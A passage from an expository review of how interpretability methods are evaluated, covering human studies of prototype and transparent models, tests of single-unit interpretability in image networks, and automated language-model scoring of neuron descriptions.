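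*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also found no clear benefit for users in a later comparison. People forecast bike demand with either a transparent model or a black box. The average error was slightly lower with the transparent model (108.75 against 115.90), but the difference was not significant.

### Choosing the more accurate of two models

People might use a model's internals to decide whether to rely on the model at all, rather than to correct single predictions. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to choose between pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. The researchers trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings. The New York model was more accurate there, so it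 was always the right choice.

Participants saw bars showing how much each feature mattered to each model. For some, the bars came from ridge or lasso regression, two linear models that keep their weights small (lasso sets many to zero). For others, they came from SHAP, a method that explains a black box after the fact by giving each feature a share of the prediction. A control group saw random bars. Each person made ten choices, using either a dense dataset of 19 numerical features or a sparse one with eight more features, most of them yes-or-no categories.

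| Explanation | Right choices, dense data | Right choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People who saw random bars, which contain no information, were right 60% of the time on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants looked at each model's error on the example listing, which was also on the screen, and chose the model with the lower error. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which matches the scores in the table almost exactly. Without the control group, lasso's 54% on the sparse data would have looked slightly better than guessing, but it was lower than the 60% for random bars.

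Ridge did best on the dense data and worst on the sparse data, where SHAP did best by a wide margin. This gives little support to the idea that simple models are more interpretable whatever the data. The number of bars had no detectable effect, although fewer features had made the apartment model much easier to predict. Simulating a model and judging its quality seem to be different skills. People saw bars rather than the linear equations, so a better display might have helped ridge and lasso.

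### How a prototype network classifies a bird

Linear models on a few columns of data are easy to write out, but image classifiers are not. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed a network, ProtoPNet, that classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with stored parts of other photographs. They argued that bird experts and doctors explain their judgements in much the same way. To identify one of 200 bird species, the network goes through these steps:

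1. A standard image network divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and turns each cell into a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. The model compares each list with 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, which are lists of the same length. It turns the squared distance d² between two lists into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.
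3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score in the grid, which indicates how strongly that part appears somewhere in the photograph.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

During training, the model learns to place patches of a bird near prototypes of its own species and away from those of other species. The training procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photograph of that species, so people can see it. In one example, the network correctly identified a red-bellied woodpecker, giving its head a similarity score of 6.499 with a prototype head and its wing a score of 4.392 with a prototype wing.

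Chen and colleagues trained six standard networks on the same images with and without the prototype layer. The prototype versions were roughly as accurate as the ordinary ones, ranging from 2.9 percentage points higher to 3.5 points lower.

They also claimed that ProtoPNet offers a level of interpretability that other interpretable deep models lack. Their evidence was the design and a set of worked examples. The design makes the explanation somewhat faithful, because the similarity scores determine the answer. But those scores compare lists of numbers produced by an ordinary network, and nobody can tell from the network why it places two patches close together.

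### Testing prototype explanations on people

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran what they describe as the first human studies of ProtoPNet. They compared it with three other methods:

- ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.
- BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image and displays it as a heat map.
- GradCAM draws a heat map after the fact for an ordinary network.

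In total they ran 19 studies, each with 50 people from Mechanical Turk.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and picked the correct one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time in the agreement task and 25% in the distinction task. The researchers used bird photographs and hid the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They also tested the two heat-map methods on everyday objects. These are the results for birds:

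| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the right one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The rate was lowest for ProtoPNet, at 53.6%, but with 50 participants that can't be distinguished from chance. In the distinction task, participants did better with the ordinary network and a heat map than with any of the three models that were interpretable by design.

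The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. When the model was wrong, people picked the right answer 26.4% of the time with GradCAM, about the same as guessing, and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not run this version for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so the only evidence about wrong predictions for prototypes comes from the agreement task.

No group in that task saw the predictions without explanations, because the species names were hidden and participants would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The results therefore show that people believe many wrong predictions, but not that the explanations made them more trusting.

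The researchers also had to simplify the prototype models. A full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, scores and weights, but participants saw mainly pairs of matching patches. A ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, but participants made only the last two decisions on the path. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity values and split the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work, and that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. These criticisms of the comparison between methods are fair. But if lay people can use a model only after researchers have removed most of it, that also counts against calling it interpretable.

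Finally, Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no relation to the model's own scores (a correlation of 0.06). For ProtoPNet, the reported correlation of −0.52 was not significant (p = 0.12), but these figures are consistent with a sample of only about ten points, which is too small to rule out a fairly strong relation.

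### Likeness to the network and likeness to the eye

Interventions on the images give better evidence that human and machine similarity differ. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that a ProtoPNet explanation makes sense only if the network gives two patches a high similarity score exactly when they look alike to a person, and they tested both directions of this condition.

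Researchers tested whether the network would score image patches as similar when people would see no resemblance. They took correctly classified photographs and searched for faint noise that would move a prototype's best match to a clearly wrong place, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. In one photograph, a prototype of a bird's head originally matched the bird's head. After a change too small for people to see, the same prototype matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score, and the network still classified the species correctly. Across 200 photographs, the search succeeded for at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of cases with one base network and 93% with another.

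Training the networks to resist such noise cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Hoffmann and colleagues admit that this result is not very surprising, since deliberately designed noise can fool most neural networks. A person using the model on ordinary photographs may never encounter such noise.

In their other, more realistic experiment, they trained ProtoPNets after compressing all the images of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, as could happen if the images came from different sources. Compressed and original photographs look nearly the same to a person. But when the researchers removed the compression from the test images, similarity scores dropped sharply and the accuracy of one network fell from 80.2% to 44.8%. The network had learned to use traces of compression to tell species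 apart, but its explanations showed heads and wings, so someone reading them would have had no reason to suspect the problem.

Mixing compressed and uncompressed images of every species during training mostly solved this, and accuracy on the original test images rose to 76.3%. But a developer has to know about the problem to apply this fix, and the prototypes did not reveal it. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general, but they are more worried about medical images, where people can't check a match as easily as they can check a bird's head.

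Two of ProtoPNet's creators later worked on *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which illustrates each prototype with several patches instead of one. If all the patches are the same shade of blue, a person can guess that colour is what matters. This makes the explanation less ambiguous, but researchers would still need to test whether the model relies on cues people can't see, such as compression.

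### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) later tested prototype explanations with ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers. They estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a prototype model's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions (p = 0.008), then to 14.3 when they also had the explanations (p = 0.6).

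Some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them. On average, explanations slightly raised the clinicians' confidence but did not significantly change their trust in the model or how appropriately they relied on it. With only ten people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Because the explanations always came last, practice could account for some of the small improvement.

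Tests like this remain rare. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, found only two studies that tested the explanations with people. Outside medicine, *EPIC* (2025) tested a method that adds prototype explanations to existing image classifiers. As in HIVE, people recognised correct predictions more often than chance but had trouble identifying wrong ones.

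Some recent evidence is positive. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with two groups of 25 people and a simulated racing car. Compared with no explanation, prototypes helped people anticipate when the driving program would fail but didn't raise overall confidence.

The largest of the newer experiments, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), tested concept bottleneck models, which first detect named concepts such as "striped chest" and then predict from those concepts alone. In two studies with 705 people, participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, or birds into two species of sparrow. They worked alone, saw only the predicted label, saw the label and the detected concepts, or could also change the concepts to see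 a new prediction. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them.

With emails, accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with labels and 83% with concepts, and the last two did not differ significantly. But on emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). This is the opposite of the apartment result. A list of six concepts may be easier to check against an email than a set of weights against an apartment, because a reader can see whether the message mentions an attachment. However, the p-value is only just below the usual threshold, and letting people change the concepts brought no further gain.

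The sparrow study did not replicate this benefit on wrong predictions. Concepts raised accuracy from 73% without help to 82% or 83%, but labels alone gave 79%, which was not significantly lower. The interactive version beat labels alone, by 86% to 79% (p = 0.049), only after Bogani and colleagues excluded the 35% of people who never changed a concept. The people who remained may have been more motivated. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, so motivation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Still, excluding people for what they did during the experiment partly undoes the random assignment.

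### Pay, baselines, wrong predictions and expertise

These experiments also paid participants differently. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee, $2.50 in the main experiment, so people earned nothing extra for studying the weights carefully. Bogani and colleagues promised £5 to the five most accurate people in each group. Neither team varied the payment, so its effect on their different results is unknown, but a bonus for accuracy is closer to a real decision, where mistakes have consequences.

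The score for guessing can also be the wrong baseline. In the Airbnb experiment, the random bars gave 60% when the expected figure was 50%. When people see a model's prediction, the score they would get by copying it is another useful baseline. Copying would have given 80% in the email and sparrow studies, so 83% is a small gain for a person and a model working together. In the ultrasound study, the model's average error was 9.4 days, and the clinicians would have done better to accept every prediction than to use their judgement, with or without explanations.

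An experiment also needs to include enough wrong predictions and report results for them separately, because an average over all cases can hide their effect. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judged cases before and after seeing the output of a model that assesses laryngeal disease from sound. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. The overall effect of such a tool depends on how often it fails, so a laboratory test with too few failures will make it look safer than it is.

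Some current studies of prototypes don't measure decisions. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people judged whether a prototype's examples showed a consistent part, then looked for the same part in a new image. This tests whether the prototype has a recognisable meaning. But the survey *Deep Prototype Learning* warns that a prototype can match its image region without driving the prediction, and that even a faithful prototype may not help clinicians. It recommends checking each of these separately, ending with a test of whether clinicians decide better with the explanations than with the predictions alone.

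Most of the participants in these experiments were lay people, who are easy to recruit but often lack the knowledge to judge a model's reasons. An ornithologist might reject a bad match between two wings that a Mechanical Turk worker would accept. Experts also vary in how much explanations help them. In the ultrasound study, neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit, but the clinicians who afterwards said the explanations were helpful tended to be the ones whose estimates had improved (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). Clinicians don't normally estimate a fetus's age by eye, so the results may not carry over to their everyday work.

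## Recognising what single units respond to in older and newer image networks

Researchers often study a full-sized image network one unit at a time, asking what kind of picture makes each unit respond. If the answer is clear for most units, researchers have some hope of explaining the circuits those units form, and eventually the whole network.

Image networks have become much more accurate since Google's GoogLeNet appeared in 2014, but two sources conflict on whether their units have also become easier to understand. A set of experiments with more than 1,900 people found no improvement. In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire describes an improvement from almost no readable units to almost all of them. Both comparisons start from the same network, which the experimenters call GoogLeNet and Cammarata calls InceptionV1.

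### Choosing between two photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people can predict which pictures activate a unit. In most of their networks a unit was a channel, which looks for the same pattern everywhere in the picture. They used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labelled training images, and each trial went like this:

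1. The researchers ranked the photographs by how strongly each one activated the unit.
2. The participant saw nine photographs from the top of the ranking on the right of the screen, and nine from the bottom on the left.
3. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from near the top of the ranking and one from near the bottom.
4. The participant chose the one that belonged with the pictures on the right, gave a confidence rating from one to three, and learned whether the choice was correct.

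A unit's score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50%. In a second version of the task, the researchers generated the 18 example pictures by feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to push the unit's activation up or down. The two pictures in the middle remained photographs.

Participants never had to say what the unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most strongly would probably all show birds, so nobody could tell whether the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky mattered. A participant could still get every trial right by matching birds with birds.

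### Nine networks and no gain from scale

The nine networks differed in size, design and training. They ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 are deeper or wider convolutional networks, and ViT-B is a transformer for images. Two more used the ResNet-50 and ViT-B designs but were trained on 400 million captioned pictures instead of ImageNet alone. The last was a ResNet-50 with extra training to resist noise designed to mislead it.

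Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units at random from each network, which avoids the problem of hand-picked examples. They drew a layer first and then a unit within it, because later layers usually have more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample. However, the pool of layers differed somewhat between networks. In GoogLeNet they drew only from the last layers of its building blocks, and in the transformers only from the feedforward layers, which process each position in the picture separately.

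Participants came from Mechanical Turk. Each did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five catch trials that had obvious answers. The researchers rejected anyone who failed more than one catch trial, finished in under 135 seconds, or nearly always chose the picture in the same position. They kept recruiting until 63 people had passed these checks for each combination of network and example type. This gave 2,520 answers per combination, with 30 different people answering for each of the 84 units.

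With real photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Neither larger networks nor more training data clearly improved scores. People scored lower on ConvNeXt and ViT than on GoogLeNet. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to people's scores with real photographs.

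Synthetic examples helped people less than real photographs did for every network the researchers tried them on. The researchers left out the two transformers because they knew of no sound way to make synthetic images for them. With synthetic examples, the more accurate networks tended to score worse, and the noise-resistant ResNet-50 scored much better than the ordinary one.

Zimmermann and colleagues report finding no practically relevant differences in interpretability between the networks. This claim is safer than their suggestion that the newest networks may have become less interpretable. They chose the number of units to detect a gap of ten percentage points, which they regarded as large enough to matter, so they could easily have missed a smaller gain or loss.

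### Less extreme photographs

A score of 80% also overstates how well people can recognise what units in all nine networks respond to, because the two photographs in the middle came from the extreme ends of the ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks, the ResNet-50s with small and large training sets, using middle photographs from less extreme positions. At the 99th percentile of activation, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others do, scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. Scores fell further at the 95th percentile.

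The researchers checked whether a unit might do one thing at its peak and something else below it, which would make the examples no guide to the harder photographs. They found that activations tailed off smoothly, without a separate cluster at the top. The units that people found easy at first were not reliably the ones they did best on when the photographs were harder. Someone who recognises a unit from its nine strongest pictures may therefore know little about how it behaves on the other million.

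### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing every unit of GoogLeNet this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could look for an automatic substitute. In their own first attempts, they tried to predict a unit's score from how concentrated its activation was in one part of the picture and from how rarely it was active, but neither measure had a meaningful relation to people's answers.

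Measures of image similarity work much better. A separate network, trained to detect which pictures look alike to people, compares each of the two middle photographs with both sets of examples and chooses in the participant's place. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed an automated measure of visual interpretability and validated it against a large set of human answers. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) reported machine scores that correlated well with the existing human scores, and a new experiment with people confirmed that the measure could distinguish easy units from hard ones.

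Because the program needs no paid participants, it could score more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. This extends the 2023 result to far more networks and suggests a slight decline rather than no change. But it is not independent evidence about whether the two-photograph task tests understanding, because a program that imitates people on the task will also imitate them where the task is a poor test, as with the birds and the feathers.

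### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

InceptionV1 became the standard example of a network with polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, partly through Cammarata's own work. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely occur together. In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues published a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and this became well-known evidence for superposition.

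Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this evidence was misread. The essay, which Cammarata describes as informal and a working hypothesis, attributes most of the trouble to InceptionV1's design, which made its later layers learn badly, and to weak tools for examining those layers. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata reports that with later improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable and the rest of the network is broadly legible too.

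Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all legible. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, one would instead expect small networks to mix cars with unrelated things.

Gao (高, 2026) describes one of the experiments in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account in the Chinese technology press. Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, though broader than the originals, and one combined the work of ten earlier curve detectors, each covering a different angle. This is evidence against superposition in that layer. But the early layers of InceptionV1 were never hard to read, so a similar experiment near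 the end of the network would be more informative.

Gao also describes the new reading of the cat-and-car neuron by Cammarata's team, who looked at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. They concluded that it detects V shapes, because pointed fox faces and jets of flame excite it, while round objects suppress it. On this account, the dog neurons in the famous circuit respond to things that face the camera and are symmetrical left to right, as dogs and cars often are. Both readings make testable predictions, as Lee and colleagues ask of any interpretation, but they are only two examples.

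### What the 99% counts

The 99–100% figure is a judgement about neurons, not a score from a test like Zimmermann's. Cammarata announces it without saying, at that point, how many neurons were examined, what counted as "easily interpretable", or whether the judges knew which network a neuron came from. These details matter a great deal for a figure so close to 100%, because a researcher who has trained a network and hopes to find it readable may in good faith accept a loose description that a stranger would reject.

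Cammarata is more explicit about a similar estimate for a language model, saying that the share of neurons with one main job depends on what someone counts as "one thing" and how far down into weak activations they look. Cammarata sees little value in a single score, and included a rough one because early reviewers felt lost without it. That is reasonable when exploring a network, but the score is a poor basis for ranking networks because changing either choice could alter the ranking.

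The early researchers studied the old design with old tools, while Cammarata studied the new design with new tools, which further complicates the before-and-after comparison. According to Gao, the new tools alone considerably raised the readable share of the original InceptionV1, so the new design can't account for the whole rise from almost none to almost all. It probably accounts for some of it, because Cammarata also recently retrained the original design and still found messy late layers.

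### Where the two results conflict

Zimmermann's and Cammarata's results disagree about GoogLeNet, the older network. Zimmermann and colleagues found no substantial relation between depth and score in most networks, except in the two trained on the very large dataset, where later layers scored higher. If GoogLeNet's late layers were close to unreadable, its scores should fall with depth. At least part of the disagreement must therefore come from the measures rather than the networks.

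The most likely reason is the task. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars can do very well on the two-photograph task. Its nine examples will include some of each, so when a car appears in the middle, the participant matches it with the cars. The early researchers would have called the same neuron uninterpretable because they could not say what its pictures had in common. If a better design turned it into a pure car neuron, its score might barely change. Zimmermann's task could therefore miss the kind of improvement that Cammarata describes.

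The two results also cover different layers, since Cammarata's figure is for the last layer and Zimmermann's scores are averages over the whole network. GoogLeNet has nine building blocks, so if each was equally likely to supply a unit, about nine of the 84 units came from the last block. If those nine scored 50% in an old network and 80% in an improved one, while the others scored 80% in both, the network's average would rise by about three points, well short of the ten that the experiment could reliably detect.

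Differences between the networks explain less. Cammarata kept size and training data the same, so that comparison is better matched than one between GoogLeNet and a ConvNeXt with 13 times as many parameters. But Gao reports that Cammarata's team found more than 99% of last-layer neurons readable in modern designs including ConvNeXt, while people in Zimmermann's experiment did worse on ConvNeXt than on GoogLeNet. The kind of unit may matter, because Zimmermann's sample could include the outputs of skip connections, where a network adds a block's result to what earlier blocks have passed along. A channel that holds this running total would be less likely to stand for one thing than a neuron inside the block.

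The judges also differed. Zimmermann's participants were lay people with no stake in the result, who spent a few seconds or so on each trial with 18 pictures. Cammarata spent many months on neurons and circuits, with better pictures and software agents to run experiments. Zimmermann and colleagues anticipated the objection that networks might already be interpretable and only lack the right method of explanation. They accepted that this was possible, but answered that they had used the two best and most common methods of the time. Cammarata in effect claims to have found better ones. An expert may well see a V shape that a hurried participant would miss, but may also see a theme where there is none, so a null baseline matters here too.

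The only baseline in Zimmermann's comparison is guessing, which is weak because even a random mixture of neurons has some photographs that activate it most, and these may look alike. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recalls a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which single neurons in image networks seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. If random combinations also scored close to 80% on the two-photograph task, the scores for all nine networks would be much weaker evidence of interpretability. Goodfire's later work on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), did use random directions as a baseline, and the image claim needs the same comparison.

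### Objections to the essay

The essay drew wide attention and some sharp criticism, much of it in an MIT Technology Review article summarised by the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026). Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

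Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, since they measure different things. Someone might be able to name what nearly every neuron in a network responds to and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. Hilton was also talking about the most capable models, not a small image classifier. His objection is strongest against readers who took the essay to mean that researchers now understand AI systems in general. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata conceded that some people had taken the claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. Cammarata also promised technical results on modern language models. Tigges and colleagues published their results on language models in November, but these can't settle the point Potts raised about image networks.

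Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the question, because it sells interpretability products and benefits if customers believe that networks can be understood. Its website offers products for language models and the life sciences, and the title of an interview with its chief technology officer, Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, mentions a research agent for $1,000 a month. This interest is a good reason to want judges from outside the company, though it doesn't make the essay wrong.

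Such a test would be cheap. Zimmermann and colleagues paid $2.79 per session, so 63 accepted participants cost about $176 for one network, plus any payments to people who failed the checks. For a few thousand dollars, someone could run last-layer neurons from the original InceptionV1, from Cammarata's improved version and from random combinations through the same task, without telling participants which was which. To catch neurons that respond to both cats and cars, they would also have to ask people to describe what the examples have in common, then test whether other people could pick the right photograph from that description alone.

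## Machine-scored descriptions of neurons and features in language models

Testing units on people is expensive, and a large language model has far more of them than an old image network. Researchers who study language models therefore often let another language model both describe a unit and check the description. This is called automated interpretability scoring, and it usually works like this:

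1. The researcher collects the passages of text that activate a unit most strongly.
2. A language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "loud sounds".
3. A judge, also a language model, gets the description and some new passages. The unit is active in some of them, usually half, and silent in the rest.
4. The judge decides for each passage whether the unit is active. The share of right answers is the unit's score, and the researcher averages it over a random sample of units.

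*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the judge's task. In detection, the judge receives plain passages, as above. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge assesses whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, the judge predicts the unit's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Simulation requires the most computation of the three.

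Unlike the two-photograph task, this test needs a description that covers everything the unit responds to. But the describing model can write "cats or cars" for a unit that responds to both, and the judge may predict the unit's activity well from that. A high score therefore shows that a short text can predict when the unit is active, but the unit may still have several unrelated triggers. The score also does not measure how the unit affects the model's output.

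When half the passages activate the neuron or feature, a judge who guesses gets half the answers right on average. Suppose the judge knows the answer from the description for a share k of the passages and guesses on the rest. The expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1. A score of 0.75 therefore means the judge knew the answer from the description for half of the passages.

### From human raters to machine judges

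Anthropic's early claims about more interpretable language models relied on human judgment. *Softmax Linear Units*, from 2022, changed the non-linear step that produces each neuron's activation. The new step, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, a positive share that is much larger for large inputs. The shares add up to one. If four neurons each have an input of 1, each gets a share of a quarter and outputs 0.25. If one neuron has an input of 4 and the other three have 0, the first outputs about 3.8. This favors representing a concept with one strongly active neuron instead of several weakly active ones.

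In randomised, blinded experiments, raters much more often could quickly see what a neuron responded to in the SoLU models than in ordinary ones, and the models performed about as well. The blinding kept the raters from favouring the new models. But *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that there were apparently only three raters and recommends a larger sample. It adds that SoLU alone hurt performance, so Anthropic partly let superposition back in to recover the lost performance.

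Anthropic then moved from changing the model to analysing it with sparse autoencoders. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the neurons' activations and focused on one with 4,096 features, which people again rated. They concluded that the typical feature was interpretable.

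Machine scoring made similar comparisons possible in much larger models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published online in 2024, compared features with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. When the researchers read 50 random features and 50 random neurons, the neurons seemed much less interpretable and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Across 100 random features and 100 random neurons, the features were significantly more interpretable on average, and their activations scored as more specific on an automated rubric. Random sampling can't show how high the features would have scored if the autoencoder had found nothing meaningful.

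### A sparse transformer and three dense ones

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give the clearest recent comparison of whole models by machine score. They trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. Each layer of their main sparse model has 8,192 neurons, but on each token the network keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In the dense models, every neuron with a positive activation contributes.

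GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described 100 random neurons from each network. It then used each description to sort 20 new examples, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.13 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.21 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.33 |
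| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues report a 43% improvement over the dense model of equal loss (0.866 versus 0.605), but both scores include the 0.5 expected from guessing. After correction for chance, the sparse model's score is 3.5 times that of the dense model with equal loss and 2.2 times that of the dense model with equal width.

Both matched comparisons are needed. The first rules out weaker text prediction as the reason the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe. The second shows that extra neurons alone don't explain the result, since a dense network with just as many scored far lower. The drawback is that the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as the smaller dense model to reach the same loss.

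But the sparse rule also changes what the judge has to predict. With eight of 8,192 neurons active, the average neuron is active on about one token in a thousand and loses all its weaker activations. A dense neuron keeps its weak activations, and some can appear among the ten active examples, although the sampling favours strong ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that single neurons in ordinary language models respond to unrelated things over a broad range of activations, while their strongest activations can be as consistent as those of learned features. So some of the sparse model's lead may come from dropping weak activations, even if its neurons are no more specialised at their peak. Scoring the dense neurons only where they are among the strongest in their layer would show how much of the lead comes from this.

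Such a test would not make the two models equally easy to understand. The sparse model computes only with the activations that survive, so a description of them covers everything the neuron does. A description that ignores a dense neuron's weak activations leaves part of what the neuron does unexplained.

Bricken and colleagues abandoned sparse architectures because, in their experience, neurons could respond to unrelated things even when only one neuron was active at a time. They explain why with a toy model. Suppose four situations, A to D, are equally common, each has its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model is certain of the next token in A but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between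 two tokens, and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes A and B.

They concluded that architectural changes can't produce a language model whose neurons each stand for one thing. The sparse transformer doesn't refute this, since a score of 0.866 is compatible with some neurons responding to several things, and a description can list two triggers. It does show that sparsity can help a great deal before it reaches that limit, at least on children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story.

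Some of the evidence comes from interventions, which the score can't replace. For a story in which hungry Jack goes looking for something to do, the full model gives the next word "eat" a probability of 0.98. The model kept 95% of that probability with only 11 neurons left on, and 20% with only those 11 removed. Setting a hunger-responsive neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For this one neuron, the result confirms that the description of when it is active fits what it does.

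All the networks have five layers and started from the same random seed. The intervals in the table therefore reflect the choice of 100 neurons but not variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues say that models this small have no neurons for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world, which may be harder to describe than neurons for loud noises.

### Networks that have learned nothing

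Adebayo and colleagues made random weights a standard check with their 2018 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of image networks with random ones and found that some popular heat maps hardly changed, so those maps could not have been explaining the trained network.

Heap and colleagues applied the check to sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

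- the normal trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model)
- the model as it was before training began
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token fresh random numbers each time it appeared.

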